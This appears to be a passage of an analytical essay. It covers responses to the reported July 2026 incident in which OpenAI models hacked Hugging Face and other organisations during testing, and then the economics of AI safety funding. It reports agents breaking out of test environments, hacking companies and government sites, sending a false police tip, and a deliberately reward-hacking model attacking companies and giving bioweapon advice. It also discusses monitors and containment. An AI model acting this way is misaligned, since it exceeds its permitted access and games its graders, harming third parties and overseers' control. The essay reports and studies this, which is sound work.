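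Schubert treats the bias as one reason to be less pessimistic, not as proof that people will always act in time. Expecting too much of others is also a mistake. In the same history, nobody fixed the valves after they had stuck nine times, and Congress let the preparedness grant shrink for years before Covid-19. This mistake can be self-defeating, because if every funder assumes that frightened governments will pay for safety, each may leave the work undone.

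Sleepwalk bias leads funders to overvalue work that others would soon do anyway, and the opposite bias leads them to neglect work that nobody else will do.

### Disasters that led to nothing

Histories of disasters mostly cover the ones that changed something. If ten accidents happen and only one leads to reform, that one gets the inquiry, the books and the anniversaries. Someone who reads only those books may wrongly conclude that accidents usually lead to reform. Hardly anyone would know about the nine stuck valves, for example, if the tenth had not caused a famous accident.

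Gallagher's study largely avoids this problem because it includes every flood that led to a federal disaster declaration, whether or not anyone remembers it. He found a response of only 9%, and it was temporary. His result is probably a better guide than Three Mile Island to the effect of an ordinary disaster.

It is also hard to tell which reforms a disaster caused. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had authorised resident inspectors in 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident, and had issued new guidance on fires in 1976. Some of the later reforms would have come anyway.

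In these cases, reactor operators, residents of flooded towns and health departments could all recover from a disaster, learn from it and prepare for another. If an AI system could permanently escape human control, people could learn only from smaller failures beforehand, and those may differ from the final one as much as Three Mile Island differed from Fukushima.

They would also have to learn quickly. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing licences almost at once and utilities founded INPO within the year. After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC took a year to write detailed guidance. It made a binding rule four years after that, when about 20 plants still had unresolved issues. Reactors changed little in those five years, but AI models could become far more capable.

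## What companies and governments did after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage, but it was the most prominent warning shot so far. OpenAI restricted its own research within days, and other companies and several governments took further steps over the next four and a half months. It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to the incident, because AI models were also becoming much more capable.

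### July and August: paused training and closer monitoring

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, and said it was tightening controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". It stopped running its most advanced models in research that let them execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It then reviewed each type of work to decide whether that work could safely resume.

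OpenAI described larger measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also extended its automatic monitoring to more training and testing. When a monitor detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and they should pause the work if they can't.

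OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. That figure applies only to monitored work, not to the company's whole computing budget. If monitored work took up a tenth of that budget, for example, monitoring would add about 2%.

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, in 2019, and later delayed GPT-4's release for seven months to test its alignment. But according to *OpenAI paces the frontier*, August 2026 was the first time it announced limits on using a model internally and on training it further.

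Other companies began to look for similar failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to investigate its own tests. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists further cases. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. On 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

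Google's hacks happened in May, two months before anyone outside OpenAI heard of the Hugging Face incident. So AI systems had already been breaking into real companies, but people only started looking for these break-ins in July. The apparent difficulty of alignment then rose quickly, although its true difficulty stayed the same.

Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and for several weeks suspended the riskier tasks it uses in reinforcement learning. By the time it announced this on 31 August, it had resumed most of the training with a new system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had previously argued it would not need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. They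 write that both companies are slowing some work but that "neither is stopping".

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the recent incidents prompted the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry thought the letter had led to the training pauses, though the companies had already carried out at least part of the pauses when they announced them.

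### September: a shelved model and a voluntary accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, much as supervisors do at some banks, with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. He thought limits on the whole industry's speed would need other companies' agreement and government support.

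On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website for health statistics in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to say so. The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unintended ways. Within hours it paused training of its latest models. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), this was its second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in new safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

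On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was much better at completing tasks, but the company's researchers had raised concerns about its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed a release by less than two months.

The week before, President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to share information about AI dangers. But Trump later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. On 29 September AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that Gan expected to do little to slow development.

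### November and December: a delay and a deadline

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety and security work. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

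In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. One likely reason the postponement is so much shorter than the delay is that Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, so it can start the large run in January with better methods than it had in November and make up much of the lost time.

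The extra safety work may be worth more than those two or three days. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety, they do nearly 12 years of one person's work. Moving them also slows the work they leave behind. In the earlier example of displaced engineers, each did half as much harm working on capabilities as good working on safety. If that ratio is right, moving an engineer from capabilities to safety is worth one and a half times as much as bringing in a safety engineer from outside the industry.

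Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company did this so that safety measures could keep up with development. People could still use its existing models.

The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI. The compact is still a proposal, and Burnham has indicated he wants international principles before a British AI law.

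On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the auditors may start a month before they have standards to apply.

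### Work that began before July

Some of this effort began before the incident, although companies announced it afterwards. In April, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected companies because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI was preparing a similarly restricted product, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026). Both companies were responding to what their own models could do.

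In the same month, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set targets before people could return to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer. Nolan and Mills and Sabin both mention the 150 engineers in their reports on Anthropic's August measures, but most of the engineers were probably not part of the response, because they had probably finished before the Hugging Face incident.

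Anthropic also did a lot of alignment work that spring without a public failure to prompt it. It was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and some of them rewarded models for cheating. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month while it rebuilt its checks. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those only after fixing them.

Unusually for preventive work, there is some evidence of what would have happened without it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as serious in the same cybersecurity simulations. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, since all 80 tasks were flawed and real training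 contained a much smaller share of flawed tasks. But it suggests that some of the most useful safety work of 2026 came before the Hugging Face incident.

Calls for a slowdown had also begun earlier. On 9 July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports. Two members of Congress cited the incident as an example of the danger when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the draft to 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The bill would let the government order large developers to shut down their most powerful models. It exempts structured testing from its rules on reporting failures, so it might not have required OpenAI to report the incident.

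State laws followed their own timetable. California's law on safety plans and incident reports, SB 53, had been in force since January. In July, Illinois's governor signed a law requiring large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. That law may eventually constrain companies more than the voluntary accord. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) was still suggesting in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what federal legislation on the most advanced AI should contain.

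### A more capable model at the same time

OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the incident and because it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI defines this as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets with little guidance. It said that Astra had played no part in the incident.

OpenAI would have had to slow work on Astra in any case. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules about dangerous capabilities, requires stronger safeguards at this level, and the company slowed Astra's development on 7 August to comply (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI first published the framework in 2023 (Maundrill, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, 2026). The framework works like the rule suggested earlier,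 which was modeled on bank regulation, except that OpenAI wrote it and can change it.

Amodei's two reasons in September were similar. He thought AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. He had seen from the incident how badly such agents could behave, and the faster progress made him think that agents able to do far more damage would arrive soon.

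This also helps explain his statement in November that no specific incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. The incident could have convinced him that the company should generally move more slowly, even if no new failure led to that six-week delay. He may also have had other motives. Twelve days earlier, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes this growing criticism and reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. In most models of races, slowing down costs a company money. If investors sometimes reward slowing down, companies may do it more than those models predict, but perhaps mainly where it is visible and cheap.

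### More security than alignment

Most of the new effort went into keeping models contained. OpenAI strengthened its test environments and separated its riskier work from the internet. Anthropic built its system for blocking escapes and asked outside testers to check their environments before each test. These measures reduce the chance that a model will attack anyone, but not its tendency to try.

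They also make public failures rarer, so safety effort could fall again, as in the thermostat comparison.

The companies did some alignment work too. OpenAI said it was using its alignment methods at more stages of training, including methods that teach models to be honest about what they have done. In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and said it had added new ones. One of them tests whether a model will break the rules of a hacking exercise that it can't solve within them. Anthropic cautioned that the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

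Neither company has said how much of its new effort went to alignment and how much to security. Alignment research takes longer and is harder to show to the public, so companies under pressure to act within weeks would naturally start with security. Better containment is useful however hard alignment turns out to be, but if alignment is hard, containment may fail once models are better at finding weaknesses than the people and programs guarding them.

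### Commitments that companies can withdraw

In February 2026, five months before the incident, Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would fall behind.

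By November Anthropic was delaying a model on its own. This does not quite contradict its position in February, because a company can take a short pause without promising to take longer ones. As one of the leading companies, it could also wait for a while without falling behind. But a company that abandons a promise when competition makes it hard to keep may abandon its next promise for the same reason.

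Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised Amodei's September essay. He agreed that a race driven by commercial incentives was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that AI companies should regulate themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and check instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

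Outside evaluators had some influence. OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to examine how its models had behaved. Anthropic planned a similar review by METR. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found signs that OpenAI's agents had tried to hack a US Department of Education website. These organisations could respond quickly because they already existed, which supports the case for building up such groups before a crisis. Amodei says Anthropic has begun to act on the promise to work with embedded evaluators.

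### How much was new

The table sorts the main responses by how clearly they added to what companies and governments were already doing.

| Response | Size | How much was new |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | New, but OpenAI also cited Astra's abilities |
| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% of the computing power monitored | A large extension of existing monitoring |
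| Anthropic's pause in riskier training | Several weeks | New |
| Anthropic's security drive | About 150 engineers | Began in April |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Less than two months before a later version | New, and based on that model's own behaviour |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks; more than 100 staff moved | New, though no single incident prompted it |
| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | Voluntary, with deadlines still to come |
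| Manchester Compact | An international agreement | Proposed |

These figures don't add up to a total, because a pause in one kind of training is hard to compare with a transfer of staff. Nobody can say how much total effort rose without also knowing what the companies were already spending. OpenAI reported that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no amount.

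By a cautious estimate, the companies gave up weeks of work on their most advanced models but delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by much less. If OpenAI's two-week pause had the same proportional effect as the AI Futures Project expects from Anthropic's delay, it delayed those capabilities by a day or less. This comparison is rough because the two companies paused different stages of training.

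The wider monitoring may matter more than the pauses. A pause ends after a few weeks, but a company has to keep paying for monitoring as long as it continues, and OpenAI now requires monitoring for all its more advanced reinforcement learning that involves tools. Government action has so far consisted mostly of voluntary commitments and proposals.

### Whether attention has faded

By early December, people showed little sign of having stopped worrying. The Associated Press was still adding failures to its timeline in October, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). These included one of Anthropic's models sending a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia, and agents of uncertain origin trying to break into a Canadian government site. Anthropic's delay and the accord's deadlines came later.

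Companies relaxed individual restrictions quickly. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that Anthropic had just released a new model, Fable 5.1, in early September and that OpenAI expected to release Astra soon. Then OpenAI paused training again, and in November Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models. Safety effort rose and fell several times instead of fading steadily.

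These four and a half months don't show how long the effect of a single warning would have lasted, because new disclosures kept bringing the subject back into the news. The period is also much shorter than the nine years or so that extra flood insurance took to disappear. A better test would be whether OpenAI still spends about 20% on monitoring after a year with no public failures, when managers under pressure to release models will have more reason to question the cost.

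### Separating the incident from rising capability

Measuring the incident's effect would require knowing what companies would have done if the same models had arrived without it. Some of OpenAI's measures allow a partial comparison. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the incident. Sol was no more capable in August than in early July, so rising capability can't easily explain why OpenAI decided to watch it more closely. On 7 August, when it found that Astra might have critical hacking ability, OpenAI added monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, which is better evidence of a response to capability.

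Even this comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI may have widened monitoring of Sol partly to prepare for Astra. The company said the two developments together had made the work more urgent.

In April, when Anthropic had a much more capable model but there had been no public incident, it limited the model's release, moved engineers to security and stopped changing its training tasks. After the July incidents, it suspended some of the training. This suggests that growing capability had already prompted the security effort and that the public failures added the pauses. But Anthropic's models had also advanced between April and August, and the company had discovered incidents of its own.

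A better test would compare developers whose models differed in strength. If those with weaker models also spent much more on safety after July, the incident itself probably had a large effect. If only companies with models close to Astra's level did so, rising capability would be the better explanation. Even this test couldn't show what developers would have done without the incident, because all of them heard about it within days.

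This would require figures that start before July 2026: how many people at each company worked on alignment and on security each month, how much computing power those people used, and how long training was stopped. The auditors and embedded evaluators now entering the companies could collect these figures. The same records would show how safety effort changes after the next failure, or after a long period without one.

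## Who pays for AI safety work and whether new money displaces old

Outside the AI companies, a few very rich donors provide much of the money for AI safety. Some of them hold their wealth mostly in AI company shares, so how much they give depends on how profitable AI looks as well as how dangerous it looks.

### Spent, committed and projected

The whole field of AI safety spent about $9 million in 2017. Donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Both figures are rough estimates, and they cover different sets of donors.

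The main donor since then has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Manifund, which makes AI safety grants and tracks other funders, Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025. That is nearly forty times what the whole field spent in 2017. The figure is uncertain, because a database of Coefficient's grants lists only $324.3 million for its entire AI fund that year.

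Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its chief executive's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), so AI received about a third. By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Much of the increase is for global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, but had funded only about $373 million of such grants by 30 November.

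Trace, Manifund's public database, lists $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, and that its totals for funders who don't report their grants are best guesses. Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the movement, found that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into reducing or studying existential risk from AI. The circle included Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who is now in prison for fraud. She counted fewer donors than Trace does, so the two totals don't conflict.

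David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that somebody had manufactured public distrust of AI. If politicians believe this, further advocacy funded by the same few people may persuade them less.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has far more wealth than Coefficient has ever given away, but it has given away little of it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or about 0.025% of what it held at the end of the year. Giving away 1% of its holdings each year would come to $1.67 billion, nearly five times what Coefficient committed to AI in 2025. One of the Foundation's three current programmes, AI Resilience, pays for technical ways to reduce AI's risks. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined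 the Foundation's board in September 2026.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, which made the promise worth $112 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. A month before the listing, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued that 5% at $100 billion if the company reached $2 trillion. At $1.5 trillion, it is worth $75 billion. The $25 billion difference is about seventy times Coefficient's AI commitments for 2025.

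Most of this money may go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic says that much of its AI safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, such as helping with AI's effects on jobs. It also says the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political donations, so political campaigns would still depend on other donors.

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, has estimated that the AI companies' listings could create $370 billion in new charitable wealth. If the owners gave away 10% a year, all causes together would receive $37 billion a year. If 2% of those donations went to AI safety, the field would receive $740 million a year, about twice Coefficient's 2025 figure.

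| Source | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field, 2017 | About $9 million | Spent (estimate) | AI safety |
| Effective altruist donors, 2019 | About $40 million | Spent (estimate) | AI safety |
| Coefficient, 2025 | $351 million | Committed | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | About $41 million | Granted | All causes |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion at the listing price | Pledged | All causes |
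| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About $75 billion at the listing price | Planned | All causes except political giving |
| New AI fortunes | About $37 billion a year | Projected | All causes |

Governments pay for safety work too, partly through institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Berger told Smith that these institutes have had trouble keeping staff, so a larger budget may not lead to much more testing.

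### Donations that depend on AI share prices

Suppose donors hold AI shares worth V, give away a fraction g of that value each year, and direct a fraction k of their gifts to AI safety. Yearly safety funding is then

F = V × g × k.

An incident that makes AI look dangerous may raise k, because worried donors move money to safety. It may also lower V, because investors expect lawsuits, strict laws or a halt to development.

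Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shares are worth $10 billion, donors give away 4% of that each year, and a quarter of their giving goes to safety. Safety gets $100 million a year. A serious incident then halves the value of the shares, and the alarmed donors raise safety's part of their giving from 25% to 35%. Safety's funding still falls to $70 million, just as people conclude that it needs more. To keep it at $100 million, the donors would have to give safety half of everything they donate.

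The earlier formula for the response rate assumed that people do more when safety looks harder, but these donors give less even though they care more. A researcher who exposed the fault behind such an incident could therefore reduce the money available to fix it. If these donors were the field's only funders, each remaining dollar would be worth about 43% more under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, so someone whose money was not invested in AI could do an unusual amount of good by giving then.

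If the donors had moved half their wealth out of AI beforehand, and that half had kept its value, they would have $7.5 billion left after the incident. At 4% and 35%, safety would get $105 million, slightly more than before.

The effect also works in the other direction. Suppose AI looks safe and profitable, the shares double in value, and the donors cut safety's part of their giving to 15%. Safety then gets $120 million, more than it got when the donors were worried. This could help if alignment is much harder than it looks, a case that received very little effort in the earlier example. But the extra money helps in that case only if donors still pay for work on dangers they can't see.

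This link affects independent evaluators of AI companies. OpenAI asked Redwood Research to examine its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of AI increasingly "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If so, an AI failure that lowers those valuations could also reduce funding for the evaluators who investigate such failures.

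In 2026, however, a public failure did not stop AI fortunes from growing. Anthropic listed at a record value four months after the Hugging Face incident, which had also led the company to find break-ins by its own models. A more harmful incident might affect share prices differently.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them relayed an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn also had a lot of their wealth tied to AI. If so, such a loss would leave few large safety donors unaffected.

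One person suggested that such a crash might be fine, because money for safety would be worth much less afterwards. That depends on why the shares fell. If AI stopped improving, dangerous systems would probably arrive later, and researchers would have more time to do the work with less money. If the shares fell because a model had escaped its developers' control, safety work would need more money. Chen also heard that Anthropic employees expect a slowdown in AI to bring down the whole economy. If that happened, moving money out of AI shares would protect donors less than in the example above.

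A donor with AI shares may also judge a proposed pause less fairly. In *Ariels Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, Ariel_ argues that people working on AI safety, or at least on AI policy, should keep no more than 10–20% of their wealth in AI, because a coordinated pause might cost them money. Another forum member had made the same choice after working for Canada's energy regulator, which bars staff from investing directly in oil and gas.

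Coefficient has promised to give the Against Malaria Foundation the shares it gets by investing in AI and biosecurity companies, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Moskovitz and Tuna also moved their own stake in Anthropic to a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. These measures reduce conflicts of interest, but a non-profit that holds AI shares still has less to give when their price falls.

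### When one donor pays for another donor's grant

Donors also respond to each other. If one pays for a project that another was going to support, the second donor can spend that money on something else.

Suppose a small donor is considering giving $1 million to a group that tests AI models, where the money would do 10 units of good. A large foundation is also considering giving the group $1 million. If the small donor gives first, the foundation will put its money into its next-best safety grant instead, which would do 7 units of good. If the foundation was otherwise certain to fund the testers, the small donor's gift adds 7 units, because the testers get $1 million either way and the gift in effect pays for the foundation's next-best grant.

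If the foundation had only a 60% chance of funding the testers, the gift adds

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 units.

The earlier formula for displaced money gives the same answer, with a response rate of −0.6 and the foundation's alternative worth 0.7 times as much. The small donor would therefore do more good by funding a project worth 9 units that nobody else would fund than by funding the testers. If the foundation's next-best grant were for malaria nets, the gift to the testers would add only 4 units to AI safety, although the nets would save lives.

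The foundation's next-best grant may also be one that a third donor was about to make, in which case that donor will fund something else too. This continues until the money reaches a project that nobody would otherwise have funded. If donors are well informed, a gift to a popular group therefore tends to be worth about as much as a gift to the best project still without money.

### What donors say about leaving room for each other

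Berger told Smith that Coefficient doesn't spend more on the health of American democracy partly because other people already support that cause. A donor who favors neglected problems will tend to withdraw from one as other donors arrive. Berger also said Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation overlap in several areas, including AI resilience, and compare notes.

Sharing their plans can keep two foundations from both turning down a project because each expects the other to fund it. It also makes displacement more likely, because each foundation then knows what the other will fund, like the players in the laboratory games.

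Some funders choose grants together. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* announced a joint 2026 funding round with Macroscopic Ventures, worth about $10 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2025. Someone who adds $1 million to a shared fund pays for whatever the fund would have supported next, so the value of their contribution depends on that grant, not on the fund's best-known successes.

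Coefficient says it leaves plenty for others to do. In July 2026 Berger said he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new donors arrived. Reid, writing about global health, said Coefficient's new commitments would not close GiveWell's funding gap and invited others to give alongside it. Neither promised that Coefficient would keep funding a project after someone else offered to pay for it, which is what a donor worried about displacement would most want to know.

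Matching can make a gift bring in more money. Anthropic gave three dollars for each dollar its early employees donated under a matching programme. If an employee would otherwise have given nothing, a $100 gift to a safety charity brought in another $300, a response rate of plus three. If the employee would otherwise have given the $100 to an animal charity with the same match, the choice moved $400 from animal charity to AI safety but added nothing to charity as a whole.

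Donors also respond to money they expect others to give. Reid explains that Coefficient expects many more funders in global health, so it is spending faster now, while saving a life still costs less than it will once they arrive. The same reasoning could apply to AI safety, since many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. A gift made before then may be worth more than the same gift a year later.

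### Small gifts after a large inflow

As donors fund the best projects, the next grant usually does less good, and Reid accepts this. In 2026, for example, GiveWell lowered the bar for its grants from eight times its benchmark to six, so a grant that barely meets the new bar does 25% less good per dollar than one that barely met the old one.

When a small donor pays for work a foundation would have funded, the gift loses as much value as the foundation's next-best grant does. If an inflow of money lowers the value of that next-best grant in the earlier example from 7 units to 5, a gift to the testers that fully displaces the foundation's money also adds 5 units instead of 7. A gift to a good project that the new donors would overlook keeps its value.

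New groups are among the easiest to overlook. In August 2023 Evan Hubinger and three other people gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that was just starting, through a Manifund programme in which individuals choose the grants. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient, which is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. However, Manifund chose this example while raising money for the programme, and says it was looking at a few successes. Timaeus might also have found its first funding elsewhere.

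Large funders have a practical reason to miss small projects. By Manifund's count, 43 of Coefficient's grant staff work on AI teams, and $351 million a year comes to about $8 million for each of them, or roughly $160,000 a week. If assessing a $50,000 grant takes a week, the employee moves only about a third of the usual amount that week. A donor who already knows the applicant can skip that assessment.

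### Money and people

Safety work has sometimes been held back by a lack of grantmakers and strong projects rather than a lack of money. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving when it was still called Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of staff able to judge such work had limited the organization's giving for a year or two. When his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. In early 2025, the organization asked for technical proposals and expected to spend about $40 million, but said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

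When money grows faster than the number of experienced people, funders may hire from each other. For example, the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen away from Coefficient to run its work on disease. He may do more good in the new job, but Coefficient has to replace him, so the field gains less than one person.

A simple model shows how an inflow changes the value of money and of labour. Let M be money, L the number of researchers, and research output Y be

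Y = √(M × L).

Each then makes the other more productive. Suppose there are 100 units of each, money quadruples, and no new researchers arrive.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research output | 100 | 200 |
| Output from one more unit of money | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Output from one more researcher | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value of one more unit of money (before = 1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Value of one more researcher (before = 1) | 1 | 1 |

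The last two rows use Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, so each unit of research is worth half as much as before. An extra researcher now produces twice as much, so their total work is worth the same as before. An extra unit of money is worth a quarter of what it was. Someone who thought it equally useful to join the field or to earn money to fund it should now prefer to join.

The value of labour would rise if money and people were harder to substitute for each other. In the extreme case, every project needs one lead researcher and a fixed budget, and money is plentiful. An extra donation then achieves nothing, while another lead researcher makes a new project possible. The same applies to people who can judge grants or found organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders, describes critical problems "that no one owns". In *What should we do about all this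 AI money?*, *Asterisk* magazine asked whether there were enough talented people to absorb the new wealth, but also whether donors were too obsessed with finding them.

Donors can pay to train more researchers, though this adds labour only after a delay. They can also pay for computing power and the use of AI models, which Coefficient offered to fund in its 2025 call for proposals. If AI systems can reliably do more of the research, donors will depend less on a few experts, and the value of an extra dollar will fall more slowly as funding grows.
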